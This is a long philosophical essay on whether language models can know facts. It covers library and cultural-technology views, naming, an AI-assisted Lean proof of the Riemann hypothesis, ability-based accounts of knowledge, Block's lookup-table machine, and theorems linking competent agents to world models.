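But the designers of a thought logger must first decide which inner states count as beliefs. They might require that a state affect the model's outputs, inferences and plans, in which case they would be using much the same evidence as an interpretationist, along with evidence from inside the system. Cappelen and Dever go further, arguing that studying a model's mechanisms can't reveal its mental states at all. That seems too strong. Even if behaviour gives researchers their first reason to attribute a belief, they can examine the mechanism to learn whether one state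 lies behind a hundred correct answers or each has a separate cause.

### Models as libraries

The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks that talk of language models' beliefs and goals starts from the wrong comparison. She regards the models as cultural technologies, like writing, printing and libraries, because they help people learn from what others have written. A library in Leeds doesn't know where the garden Koraku-en is, even if it owns a book that readers can use to find out.

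Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, call the debate about large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". By "social technologies" they mean arrangements such as markets and bureaucracies. A market price, for example, reflects what thousands of buyers and sellers know and want, though none of them could have worked it out alone. Farrell and Shalizi repeat the view in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), arguing that people misclassify large models if they expect them to become agents with their own motives.

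Goddu and colleagues also deny that models are agents, but the cultural view explains differently why models are useful. On this view, models' answers are often true because people wrote down many truths. It also predicts that models will be much better at passing on old solutions than at finding new ones.

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik tested this prediction in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*. In one problem, a person had to draw a circle without a compass, and could choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove. Most people associate a ruler with a compass, but the teapot has a round base that can be traced. Children and adults usually chose objects like the teapot, and the language models of 2023 did so less reliably. The paper's full title says that models can't do such things "yet", so the prediction was open to revision from the start.

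The library comparison also leaves out how a model selects its words. Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, points out that even if a model only repeated passages from its training data, it would have to work out which passage suited the question. This is a hard inference problem, which in a library the reader or a librarian has to solve.

### New names for new things

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call the view that models are only cultural technologies "bibliotechnism". One obvious objection is that language models write sentences nobody has written before, and these sentences seem to mean something. Unlike a photocopy, a new sentence has no original to get its meaning from.

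Lederman and Mahowald think bibliotechnism can survive this objection. They start with an n-gram model, a simple text generator that chooses each word based on which words most often followed the previous few in a body of text. It may join the beginning of one person's sentence to the end of another's. The resulting sentence is new, but its words and phrases still have the meanings people gave them. Lederman and Mahowald then extend this explanation step by step to modern language models.

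They find names for new things much harder to explain. Suppose a guest describes a corner of the hotel garden that has no name and asks the chatbot to choose one. It suggests "Wren's Elbow" and adds that Wren's Elbow probably gets the evening sun. The name appears to refer to that corner, but it can't have inherited its reference from earlier text because nobody had used it before. If a member of staff had invented the name, we would say that it referred to the corner because she intended it to. The same explanation would work for the chatbot if it had intentions.

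A defender of bibliotechnism might say that the guest gives the name its reference when she reads and accepts it. But then the chatbot's remark about the evening sun would have been about nothing until she read it. Lederman and Mahowald argue that such repairs make bibliotechnism so complicated that it loses much of its appeal, and that the view predicts the chatbot's behaviour less well than the hypothesis that the chatbot has beliefs, desires and intentions.

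For an interpretationist, a better explanation of behaviour is a reason to believe that the chatbot has these states. Lederman and Mahowald add that someone who is only partly convinced of interpretationism should also move in this direction. Let A be the claim that language models have beliefs and intentions, and I the claim that interpretationism is true. Then

P(A) = P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I).

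A reader might give interpretationism a 30% chance of being true. If she thinks A is 40% likely if interpretationism is true and 10% likely if it is false, her overall probability for A is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 19%. If the naming examples raise the 40% to 80% and change nothing else, her overall probability rises to 31%. These figures are invented, but they show how the argument could be sound and still leave her thinking that language models probably have no beliefs.

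Some philosophers reject the assumption that the chatbot's words refer to anything. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that meaning requires certain intentions, which language models can't plausibly have, but accepts that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from the outputs. If so, the guest could learn something from the chatbot's words even though they have no meaning as the chatbot produced them.

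### A theorem nobody had written down

Recent mathematics gives the library view a more difficult test than the teapot. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s for which the sum itself has no finite value. Apart from the negative even numbers, every s at which the function equals zero should have real part 1/2. The hypothesis matters because the positions of these zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

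In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a research version of its model Claude had raised the proportion of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Claude drew on decades of earlier research, and the company did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a full proof. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a full proof. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, rather than as a paper in English.

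No library contained this proof. The hard part was finding the steps, and Claude relied on earlier mathematics to find them, as any mathematician would. A defender of the cultural view can say that the proof was implicit in what people had written, since it follows from their axioms and definitions. But the same is true of the theorems that people proved themselves, and nobody concludes that mathematicians only pass on what Euclid wrote.

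So language models don't merely transmit what people have already worked out. Farrell and colleagues can accept this, because they say only that we shouldn't view large models *primarily* as agents. The proof does build on Mathlib, a large collection of mathematics people have written in Lean. But Farrell and colleagues can no longer say that transmission explains everything valuable in a model's output.

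Novelty doesn't establish knowledge either. A pocket calculator can multiply two numbers and get a result that nobody has ever written down. Its designers already knew that its procedure would give the answer, whereas nobody had a procedure for proving the Riemann hypothesis. This makes it more tempting to credit Claude with knowing the theorem, but the user and the proof-checkers also have some claim to knowing it.

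### Who knows the theorem?

Anyone who understands the Riemann Hypothesis can now know that it is true without having to trust Claude, as *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several proof-checkers accepted the proof. One mathematician, Sutherland, ran his checks with Claude's help (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), but the proof-checkers produced the results.

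This is a reliable way to reach a true belief, and most people who use it won't be right by luck. Philosophers disagree about what else it gives them. In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), Eamon Duede and Kevin Davey argued that people can get a priori knowledge, which doesn't rest on observation, from a machine whose workings they can't follow, if a proof-checker that automates human checking is attached to it. They argued that this holds even if the proof is too long for anyone to survey.

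Duede has since stressed what such knowledge lacks. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that mathematicians value proofs because they can share them, understand them and, in principle, check them without trusting anyone. The Lean proof doesn't yet allow this. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Someone can know that a theorem is true without knowing why, so Buzzard's remark is compatible with his knowing the theorem.

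Alpöge knows it in the same way, and he also knows something about how the work went. He says Claude "far outpaced" him near the finish. Cutts (2026) says in *AI is turning math into a science* that mathematicians are used to being both telescope and astronomer, and that AI is changing this. When an astronomer discovers a moon, she knows that it exists and her telescope doesn't. But she decides where to point the telescope and interprets what she sees. If Claude chose many of the steps and could tell which ones were worth pursuing, it did part of the astronomer's job too.

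Whether Claude knows the theorem depends on what "Claude" refers to. If its weights stayed the same during the work, the same model would probably still describe the hypothesis as unproved in a new conversation without web access. The weights enabled Claude to find the proof, but they didn't contain the result. A better candidate for the knower is the whole system that produced the proof, including the model, its working files and the Lean checker. This system plausibly meets Paul's three conditions: the theorem is true, the system's states guided its search and final output, and the checker made it reliable by rejecting steps that didn't follow.

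Interpretationists have a good case too, because it is hard to explain, without mentioning goals and beliefs, how anyone could produce a long chain of new and correct steps towards a chosen conclusion. Goddu and colleagues would reply that Alpöge chose the conclusion and that only people care whether it is true. Claude may also know that the theorem is true without understanding why, as Buzzard does. The proof alone can't settle this, because a long search that a checker corrects at every step might succeed without any overall grasp of the argument.

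### How people use the word "knows"

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, approaches such questions by asking how people use words. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (first posted in 2022), he considers a model that completes "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with "Burundi". He argues that knowing this word is likely to come next is not the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. People learned to use "knows" about each other, in a shared life where they look things up, discover mistakes and change their minds. A bare language model takes no part in that life, so Shanahan warns against using the word for a model in the same way as for a person.

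Shanahan doesn't object to all such talk. It is harmless to say that a watch doesn't know the clocks have changed, because nobody will assume the watch has the other traits that usually go with knowledge. The word is more misleading when a machine converses so well that people may assume it has them. Shanahan also distinguishes the bare model from larger systems that include it, and thinks the word becomes more appropriate as a system becomes able to check its claims against the world. The arrangement that proved the Riemann hypothesis could at least check its claims against the rules of logic.

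Cappelen and Dever also appeal to ordinary usage but reach the opposite conclusion. They can point out that millions of people now say that chatbots know things and don't take it back. If use determines meaning, the word may already apply to chatbots. Shanahan's warning still matters in practice, because people can agree to use a word but expect different things when they hear it. For example, a guest who hears that the chatbot knows where the garden is may expect it to find another way there when the dining room is closed.

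## Can knowing a fact consist in abilities?

Knowing where the garden is may just be the ability to do things like answer a guest's question, correct her when she sets off the wrong way and find her another route. The definition of instrumental knowledge in Yildirim and Paul's preprint suggests this view. Many philosophers have instead followed Ryle in distinguishing knowing a fact from being able to do something.

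### Knowing how to swim

Ryle attacked the idea that people act intelligently by first consulting facts. A good cook, on this view, considers some facts about eggs and heat and then applies them. Ryle objected that a person can also consider facts well or badly, since a foolish cook might consider the wrong ones. If every intelligent act required an earlier intelligent act of considering facts, the cook would have to consider which facts to consider, and before that how to choose those, and she would never start cooking. Ryle concluded that knowing how to cook is not a matter of knowing facts.

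The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two other arguments for the same conclusion. Someone can read every book about swimming and still be unable to swim, so knowing the facts doesn't seem to be enough for knowing how. And one person can know better than another how to swim, but it sounds odd to say that one person knows better than another that Berlin is the capital of Germany.

Stanley and Williamson replied in 2001 that people can use their knowledge of a fact without considering it. In an example they borrowed from the philosopher Carl Ginet, someone who opens a door uses her knowledge that turning the knob will open it, but she doesn't have to state this to herself first. If she doesn't have to, Ryle's regress doesn't start.

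On Stanley and Williamson's account, a woman knows how to swim if she knows, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for her to swim. "Knows how to swim" then works like "knows where to swim" or "knows when to swim", which describe knowledge of facts. But someone who doesn't know how to swim could point at a lifeguard swimming and correctly think, "That is a way for me to swim." Stanley and Williamson therefore add that she has to think of the way practically, as swimmers do. Critics suspect that thinking of a way practically just means being able to do it, which would make the account a version of Ryle's view. Stanley and Williamson deny this, and they also deny that knowing how requires ability, because they think a pianist who loses both arms still knows how to play.

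Their view makes it harder to say that a language model has know-how but knows no facts. On their account, a model that knows how to translate a letter knows a fact, namely that a certain way is a way to translate the letter. Someone who denies that the model knows any facts would have to say that it can translate the letter without knowing how.

### Facts as abilities

In *How to Know*, Hetherington (2011) treats knowing a fact as a kind of knowing how, a view he calls practicalism. On this view, knowing that Koraku-en is in Okayama is an ability to represent that fact accurately in various ways, such as stating it, answering a question about it or reasoning from it. Believing it is another way of exercising the ability. In *Knowledge as Potential for Action*, he argues that all knowledge is knowing how to act. Some scholars have found a similar idea in Plato. According to an older entry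 in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Gould argued in 1955 that for Plato, to know the good is to know how to be moral.

Practicalism easily accounts for Albert, the quiz contestant who gives the right date while thinking he is guessing. He can give the date when asked, but he wouldn't bet on it or correct a friend who got it wrong. A practicalist can say that he has only some of the abilities that make up knowing the date, so he knows it less well than a historian does. If that is right, knowledge of facts comes in degrees, which undermines one of the arguments for separating it from knowing how.

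Practicalism depends on Ryle being right that knowing how is an ability. If Stanley and Williamson are right, knowing how is knowledge of a fact, and Hetherington would be explaining knowledge of facts in terms of knowledge of facts.

In 2012 the philosopher Robert Stalnaker defended a related view, which Paul adopts, that to know a fact is to have information available to guide what one does. A traveller who knows that Koraku-en is in Okayama can use this to buy the right ticket, get off at the right station or talk a friend out of going to Kyoto. Hetherington describes her knowledge by what she can do, while Stalnaker also mentions the information she has, which all these actions draw on.

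### When something blocks the ability

A woman who can no longer speak or move after a stroke may still know that Berlin is the capital of Germany, even though she can't say so. One reply is that she can still reason from the fact or picture Berlin on a map. But this reply doesn't cover someone under a general anaesthetic, who can't do those things either but hasn't forgotten what the capital of Germany is.

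Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), offers a better reply. He is writing about intelligence, but his distinction between dispositions and capacities applies just as well to knowledge. Let i be an input, o an output and s an internal state. Then, roughly:

disposition: if i occurs, the system produces o;

capacity: if the system is in state s and i occurs, the system produces o.

The state s might include being awake, wanting to answer and having working muscles. The paralysed woman has lost the disposition to say "Berlin" but kept the capacity. The same is true of a spy who pretends to know nothing about Germany.

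Something similar can happen to a chatbot. Suppose the hotel closes its garden for repairs and installs a filter that deletes any reply mentioning it. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) hold that if such a filter is perfect, the model keeps its general ability, but the system made up of the model and the filter lacks it. In the same way, a person has the general ability to break a vase even while thick bubble wrap protects it.

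There has to be some limit on what s can include, or everyone would have nearly every capacity. Block points out that Jimmy Carter could have borne children if surgeons had given him a womb, but this doesn't mean he had the capacity to bear children. Similarly, developers could train a network to locate gardens it has never read about, but it doesn't already know where they are. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls capabilities "latent" if users can bring them out by prompting a model or steering it (adjusting its internal activity as it runs), and "absent" if they require further training.

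The line is less sharp than this suggests. Harding and Sharadin observe that if very little training brings out an ability, that is some evidence that the model already had it. With facts, the content of the training also matters. If developers train a model on a hundred other gardens and it then places Koraku-en correctly, the new examples probably didn't teach it where Koraku-en is. They may have taught it the location if Koraku-en was one of the hundred.

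The anaesthetised woman raises a harder problem for the ability view. She would answer correctly if she were awake. A woman who has forgotten the capital would also answer correctly if she were awake and her memory came back. To explain why only the first woman knows, we have to say that she has kept something the second has lost. That looks like a claim about something stored in her head that enables her to answer.

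### Does knowledge explain the ability?

It seems natural to say that a hotel receptionist can direct guests to the garden because she knows where it is. But this explains nothing if knowing where the garden is just means being able to direct people there and do similar things. It resembles the explanation in Molière's play that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which just means a power to cause sleep.

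Ryle might not have minded, since he held that brittleness is only the fact that something breaks easily, not a cause of its breaking. An ability can still explain a particular event. If a glass broke because it was brittle, it probably didn't take a hard blow to break it. If the receptionist gave the right directions because she knows the way, she wasn't guessing or repeating what someone had just told her. Her general ability explains this one success, but it doesn't explain why she has the ability.

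Block suggests in a note that we should go further and look for the mechanism. Suppose intelligence and the capacity to respond sensibly always go together because both depend on a certain cognitive structure. Then, he argues, intelligence is that structure, not the capacity. Someone could similarly argue that knowing where the garden is consists in having the right memory, and that being able to give directions is only a result.

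But very different structures might support the same knowledge. Block himself imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, though their minds process information quite differently. He thinks it would be chauvinistic to deny that they are intelligent. If a Martian can know where the garden is, this knowledge can't be a structure that only human brains have.

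Hetherington could say that the Martian and the receptionist share an ability. But they may also share a state that carries the information, which each of them uses for different purposes. This view is close to Stalnaker's account, and it makes "because she knows where it is" a real explanation of the receptionist's many successes, since that state is their common cause.

Whether a language model's successes have a common cause is an empirical question. If the same state guides everything a model says about where the garden Koraku-en is, saying that the model knows its location helps to explain the answers. If each answer comes from a separate pattern in the training text, attributing knowledge to the model only summarises what it got right.

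### A machine that looks everything up

The hotel's two chatbots gave the same replies to every question on a list, one by looking them up and the other by using a plan. Block uses an extreme version of this kind of case to try to refute the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types. That view descends from Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test machines by typed conversation. Block describes a machine that has this capacity but no intelligence.

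Block imagines a large team of programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which at least one side talks sense. They might work out the replies by asking what his Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with it and prints the second sentence. When the judge types again, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three sentences so far and prints the fourth. It can continue like this for an hour without giving a foolish reply. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and any clever pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of.

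Block compares the machine to Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. But Block thinks the machine is unintelligent because its processing is extremely simple, not because it copies. It would be just as stupid if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers to copy.

It would also be extremely large. Block considers an objection that starts from an estimate by the psychologist George Miller, that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. Suppose, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are

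(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

possible conversations. Block also describes a more economical machine, which stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point. Only the judge's remarks then multiply. For three remarks, the machine needs 10¹⁵ + 10³⁰ + 10⁴⁵ replies, which is roughly 10⁴⁵ because the last term is so much larger than the others.

| Remarks by the judge | Possible conversations | Replies in the economical version |
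|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ |
| 3 | 10⁹⁰ | 10⁴⁵ |
| 6 | 10¹⁸⁰ | 10⁹⁰ |
| 50 | 10¹⁵⁰⁰ | 10⁷⁵⁰ |

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if each reply took only one atom to store, the economical machine would run out of atoms at the judge's sixth remark.

Block doesn't think this answers him. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and such a claim has to hold in every possible case, including those our physics rules out. He adds that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, which would remove the limit on storage. More importantly, limits on storage are a matter of physics and have no bearing on the nature of thought. This is a good reply to anyone who *defines* intelligence, or knowledge, as a capacity to respond.

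The size of the table matters much more when we ask what a chatbot's behaviour is evidence of. A network might have a trillion (10¹²) weights, but the table needs a thousand times that many replies just for the judge's first remark. If a network of that size responds sensibly to almost anything people type, it can't be using such a table, so it must be using the same weights for many different replies.

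It might still be using simpler tricks. Block suggests a machine that combines a fairly small table with the methods of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords and turning "you" into "I". This is closer to what sceptics now have in mind. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces the dispute between those who credit language models with human-like capacities and those who attribute their success to shallow pattern matching to deeper disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

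Block's argument also doesn't require researchers to stop relying on behaviour. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that current methods of matching a network's internal features to beliefs or desires are too fragile, and that researchers should ground such work in behaviour. They could be right even if Block is right about intelligence, because behaviour can be good evidence of intelligence without constituting it, just as a fever is good evidence of an infection.

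Knowledge also differs from intelligence in that there is nothing wrong with looking up a fact like the location of Koraku-en, since nobody could work it out from first principles. Someone who knows it has stored it and retrieves it when she needs it. Block's table also stores the fact, but separately in each of a vast number of conversations, so changing "Okayama" to "Kyoto" in one would leave all the others the same.

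### What it takes for a network to have an ability

So far we have taken it for granted that networks have abilities, but it isn't obvious what this means. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. It could produce the right answer to any sum, but it can't add. An ability therefore requires some reliability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) expresses this as a threshold. If P(q) is the probability that a model solves problem q, the model can reliably solve q when

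P(q) ≥ δ,

where δ is a chosen minimum, such as 0.9. When P(q) is practically zero, the problem is out of the model's reach, and in between the model solves it only sometimes.

A threshold excludes lucky guesses but not answers that are reliably right for the wrong reason. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever she asks, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model will get this right every time without adding the two numbers.

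Their solution adapts an old idea, that a person is able to do something if she would do it if she tried. They don't want to assume that networks try to do things in the ordinary sense, so they give the word a technical one. A model "tries" to perform a task if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. They propose a test with two parts:

1. The output changes when someone changes the input in a way that matters to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24.
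2. The output stays the same when someone changes the input in a way that doesn't matter, such as asking for "the sum of 23 and 34".

The model instructed to output 57 fails the first part. A model asked for a random number between 50 and 60 might also reply "57", but it would fail the second part. A model that often fails to carry the one can pass both parts even though it gets sums wrong, because it is still trying to add.

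On this account, a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds when it tries under some background conditions. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the network itself, so the background conditions include the prompt and the procedure for choosing a token from the network's scores.

### A model that needs the right prompt

Suppose a model usually responds to "Where is Koraku-en?" with a remark about how peaceful Japanese gardens are. If the prompt first gives three other gardens and their cities, the model replies "Okayama". A third prompt includes a list of all the answers. The figures below are invented and cover the same 100 gardens for each prompt.

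| Prompt | Right answers | Attempts | Share of attempts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 18 | 20 | 90% |
| Three examples first | 88 | 95 | 93% |
| List of answers included | 100 | 0 | none to count |

If we judge by right answers alone, the model knows the locations of almost five times as many gardens when it is given the examples. But the examples were about other gardens, so it can't have learned these locations from them. Harding and Sharadin would say that the examples mainly got the model to try. By contrast, they think that prompting a model to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed when it does try.

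With the third prompt, the model scores perfectly but never attempts the task, because it is trying to report what the list says, not where the garden is. If someone edits the list to put Koraku-en in Kyoto, the model will answer "Kyoto", although the question hasn't changed. Harding and Sharadin let evaluators choose the prompt that suits each model best, so without the requirement that the model try, evaluators could credit any model with an ability by putting the answers in its prompt.

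On their account, the model is able to locate most of these gardens, even though it rarely does so when asked plainly. *The Master Key Hypothesis* uses a stricter standard, by which a capability is present only if the model's average performance over a range of prompts is well above a baseline and survives small changes in wording. By that standard, this model's ability might be only latent.

The stricter standard is more useful to a hotel that uses a model to answer guests' questions, because guests won't include three examples with each question. Harding and Sharadin's standard is better for finding out what a model has learned. Stalnaker's account of knowledge makes sense of both standards, because it allows information to be more or less available. For example, a woman who can recall a name only after hearing its first letter has the information, but it is of little use to her when she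 meets that person at a party.

However, the conditional account has trouble with a model that never tries. Suppose developers train the model so thoroughly not to discuss gardens that no prompt will get it to. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems to have lost the ability. Keith Lehrer raised the same problem with a human case, in which someone has such a strong aversion to red sweets that he can't bring himself to try taking one, though he would succeed if he did.

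As a possible repair, Harding and Sharadin suggest requiring that some action that would lead to success be practically available to the model. A language model would then have to be reasonably likely to produce suitable text. The model that never discusses gardens would lack the ability, but its weights may still contain the locations, much as the anaesthetised woman's brain still contains the name of Germany's capital. If we say that she knows and the model doesn't, we need a reason for treating them differently. One possible reason is that her condition is temporary, but the woman with the stroke also knows, and she may never recover.

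### Excluding the table

Harding and Sharadin's test does not exclude Block's table. The table's reply changes if the judge asks about another garden, and stays the same if he rewords the question. They accept something similar in the case of Kevin, who seems able to tell genuine Ming vases from forgeries but has only memorised the ones in the test. If he had memorised *every* Ming vase, they say, it would be fair to credit him with the ability. They also accept that no behavioural test can separate two capacities that always produce the same behaviour, and they allow evaluators to look at a model's internal states too.

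Adding more abilities to the definition won't exclude the table either. Someone might require a knower to be able to learn, for example by giving new directions after a guest says the garden has moved. But the programmers have already listed the conversations in which a guest says this, with sensible replies. They can do the same for any other ability that shows up in a conversation of limited length.

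Block also considers an objection based on the view of the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that the task of intelligence is to avoid an exponential explosion of search. The objection amends the definition of intelligence to require that a system respond sensibly without such an explosion. Block answers that this concedes his point, because the new condition concerns how a system produces its responses. He also thinks the condition is hard to state. If a system only has to postpone the explosion, a trimmed version of his table might pass a short test, but if it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not count as intelligent.

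Stalnaker's account suggests a more promising condition for knowing a fact. The same stored information must guide many uses of the fact, so that changing the information would change those uses together. The hotel's chatbot with an internal plan meets this condition, because moving the garden on the plan would change the chatbot's directions from every room. Block's table fails because each reply has its own entry. The condition doesn't favour brains over networks, and it allows a system's knowledge to explain its abilities.

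A defender of the ability view could accept this condition and say that the stored information matters only because of what it enables a system to do. But with this condition, two systems could respond identically to every possible input while only one of them knew the fact. Their abilities would be the same, so the view would no longer explain knowledge purely in terms of abilities.

Yildirim and Paul could keep the simpler definition in their preprint and accept that Block's table has instrumental knowledge. That would not be absurd if the purpose of the concept is to identify which systems to ask for information, since the table would give a guest excellent directions. For systems that people can build, the choice of definition may matter less than it seems. A system with limited memory can't store a separate reply for every occasion, and one proof shows that agents good enough at certain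 tasks must encode a model of their surroundings.

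## Does enough ability require a world model?

Yildirim and Paul think a language model can be very capable while having only a rough and partial model of the world. But perhaps no system can become good at enough tasks without learning how its surroundings work. If so, any system with enough instrumental knowledge would also have the world model that worldly knowledge requires.

### Robots without maps

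Brooks (1991) argued in *Intelligence Without Representation* that intelligent systems don't need a central model of the world. He and his colleagues had built mobile robots that worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. Such a robot has many simple parts that run side by side, each linking perception directly to action, rather than one part that builds a map and another that plans with it. One part might turn the robot away from anything too close while another steers it towards open space. On this view the world is its own best model, since a robot that can look at the office doesn't need a copy of it.

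This works well for wandering about, but it is harder to see how a robot could use it to choose between going through the dining room or the kitchen to reach the garden when it can see neither room. Still, engineers have since trained many "model-free" agents, which learn what to do without an explicit model of their surroundings, and some can handle a wide range of tasks.

In 1970, the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed to have proved that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Their theorem shows much less, because even a controller that does the same thing in every state would qualify as a "model". In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a stronger result, that an agent must encode an accurate model of its environment if it can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals.

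### What the theorem says

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with probability P. The agent can always see which state it is in, the probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent has at least two actions and chooses among them without randomness.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine these as sub-goals in a set order, and a goal can also allow alternative sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine by a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and alert her. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

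The failure rate, δ, compares the agent with the best possible one. For every goal up to depth n,

agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success.

If the best possible agent would repair the machine or find the engineer 80% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who knows how such an agent would act in pursuit of each goal can calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

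|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Goal depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 501 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 501 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.02 |

The error shrinks as the goals get longer. In the third row, the agent may do only a tenth as well as it could, but its choices still determine the probability to within 0.1 because the goals are very long. Although small, the error of 0.02 in the last row is twice the probability itself, so an agent can meet the theorem's conditions while treating a one-in-a-hundred event as if it never happened.

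Older theorems, such as the one the statistician Leonard Savage proved in the 1950s, show that an agent with sufficiently consistent preferences acts *as if* it had certain beliefs, but those beliefs could all be false. Richens and colleagues recover the real probabilities, so their theorem is more relevant to knowledge, since nobody can know something false.

### How choices give probabilities away

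Suppose a hotel's delivery robot uses a garden door that sticks. In this invented example, the door opens on 70% of pushes. We give the robot an either-or goal:

- flash its light, and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes; or
- beep, and then have the door open more than k times in ten pushes.

The robot can't change how often the door opens, so all it can do is choose the likelier alternative. It also has to flash or beep before it starts pushing, so its choice must depend on what it has already learned.

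| k | Door opens at most k times | Door opens more than k times | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Beep |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Beep |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Flash |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Flash |

As we raise k, the best possible robot switches from beeping to flashing at k = 7. Dividing 7 by the ten pushes gives 0.7, the probability that the door opens. We get this number from the robot's choices alone, without looking inside it.

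A robot with a δ of 0.1 must also switch at 7, because at every other value of k the gap between the alternatives is too large for it to choose the worse one. If δ is 0.5, the robot has more room for error and might switch at 6, 7 or 8, so our estimate could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. More pushes would narrow the range. Each push adds two sub-goals, one for reaching the door and pushing it and one for the result, so a goal with ten pushes and the initial signal has a depth of 21.

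The proof uses the same method for every transition in the environment. It requires only that the agent be good at a fairly small set of either-or goals like these, not at every possible goal.

### Recovering models from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount, and estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. For queries at depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least training to 0.034 for those with the most.

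Every agent failed completely at some of the goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the method still worked well on average. Raising the depth from 50 to 600 barely helped with the least-trained agents, whose average error fell only to 0.155, probably because the method had already recovered the agents' own incorrect model of the environment.

These agents did have a model of their environment, because Richens and colleagues built them to estimate its transition probabilities from experience and plan with the estimates. The method for recovering the model had no access to those estimates, so the experiment shows that an outsider can recover a model from behaviour alone. It doesn't show that an agent built without a model will come to encode one.

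Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of this in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*. They studied model-free agents that learn, for each goal, how much reward to expect after each action. With a single goal, these estimates may contain little information about where an action leads. In a maze, an agent might learn that a door leads to a room five steps from the exit, but several rooms may be that far away. If it also learns the room's distance from the kitchen and from the stairs, fewer rooms fit, and with enough such distances only one does.

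Letcher and colleagues recovered almost perfect models of a small four-room world from such estimates. They needed one goal when the result of every move was certain, four when wind could blow the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could be teleported. Agents that performed better also had more accurate implicit models, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Their method needs access to the agent's reward estimates as well as its choices, unlike that of Richens and colleagues.

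### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues' second theorem is about "myopic" agents, whose goals concern only what happens immediately after their next action. Even a perfect agent of this kind need not encode any of the transition probabilities.

Suppose the robot can push or pull the door, and its only aim is for the door to be open after its next action. If it pushes, we learn only that pushing is at least as likely to work as pulling. The probabilities could be 90% and 20%, or 2% and 1%. The proof considers environments in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then equally good, so a perfect agent could make any choices whatever the probabilities are, and its choices put no limits on any single probability.

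The theorem that a myopic agent can perform perfectly without a world model doesn't apply to a perfect next-token predictor. A base model resembles a myopic agent because pre-training rewards it only for predicting the next token. But the theorem relies on behaviour that hides the transition probabilities, as a myopic agent's does because it shows only which action the agent prefers. Pre-training rewards a language model for giving accurate probabilities, so a perfect predictor would output the transition probabilities of text.

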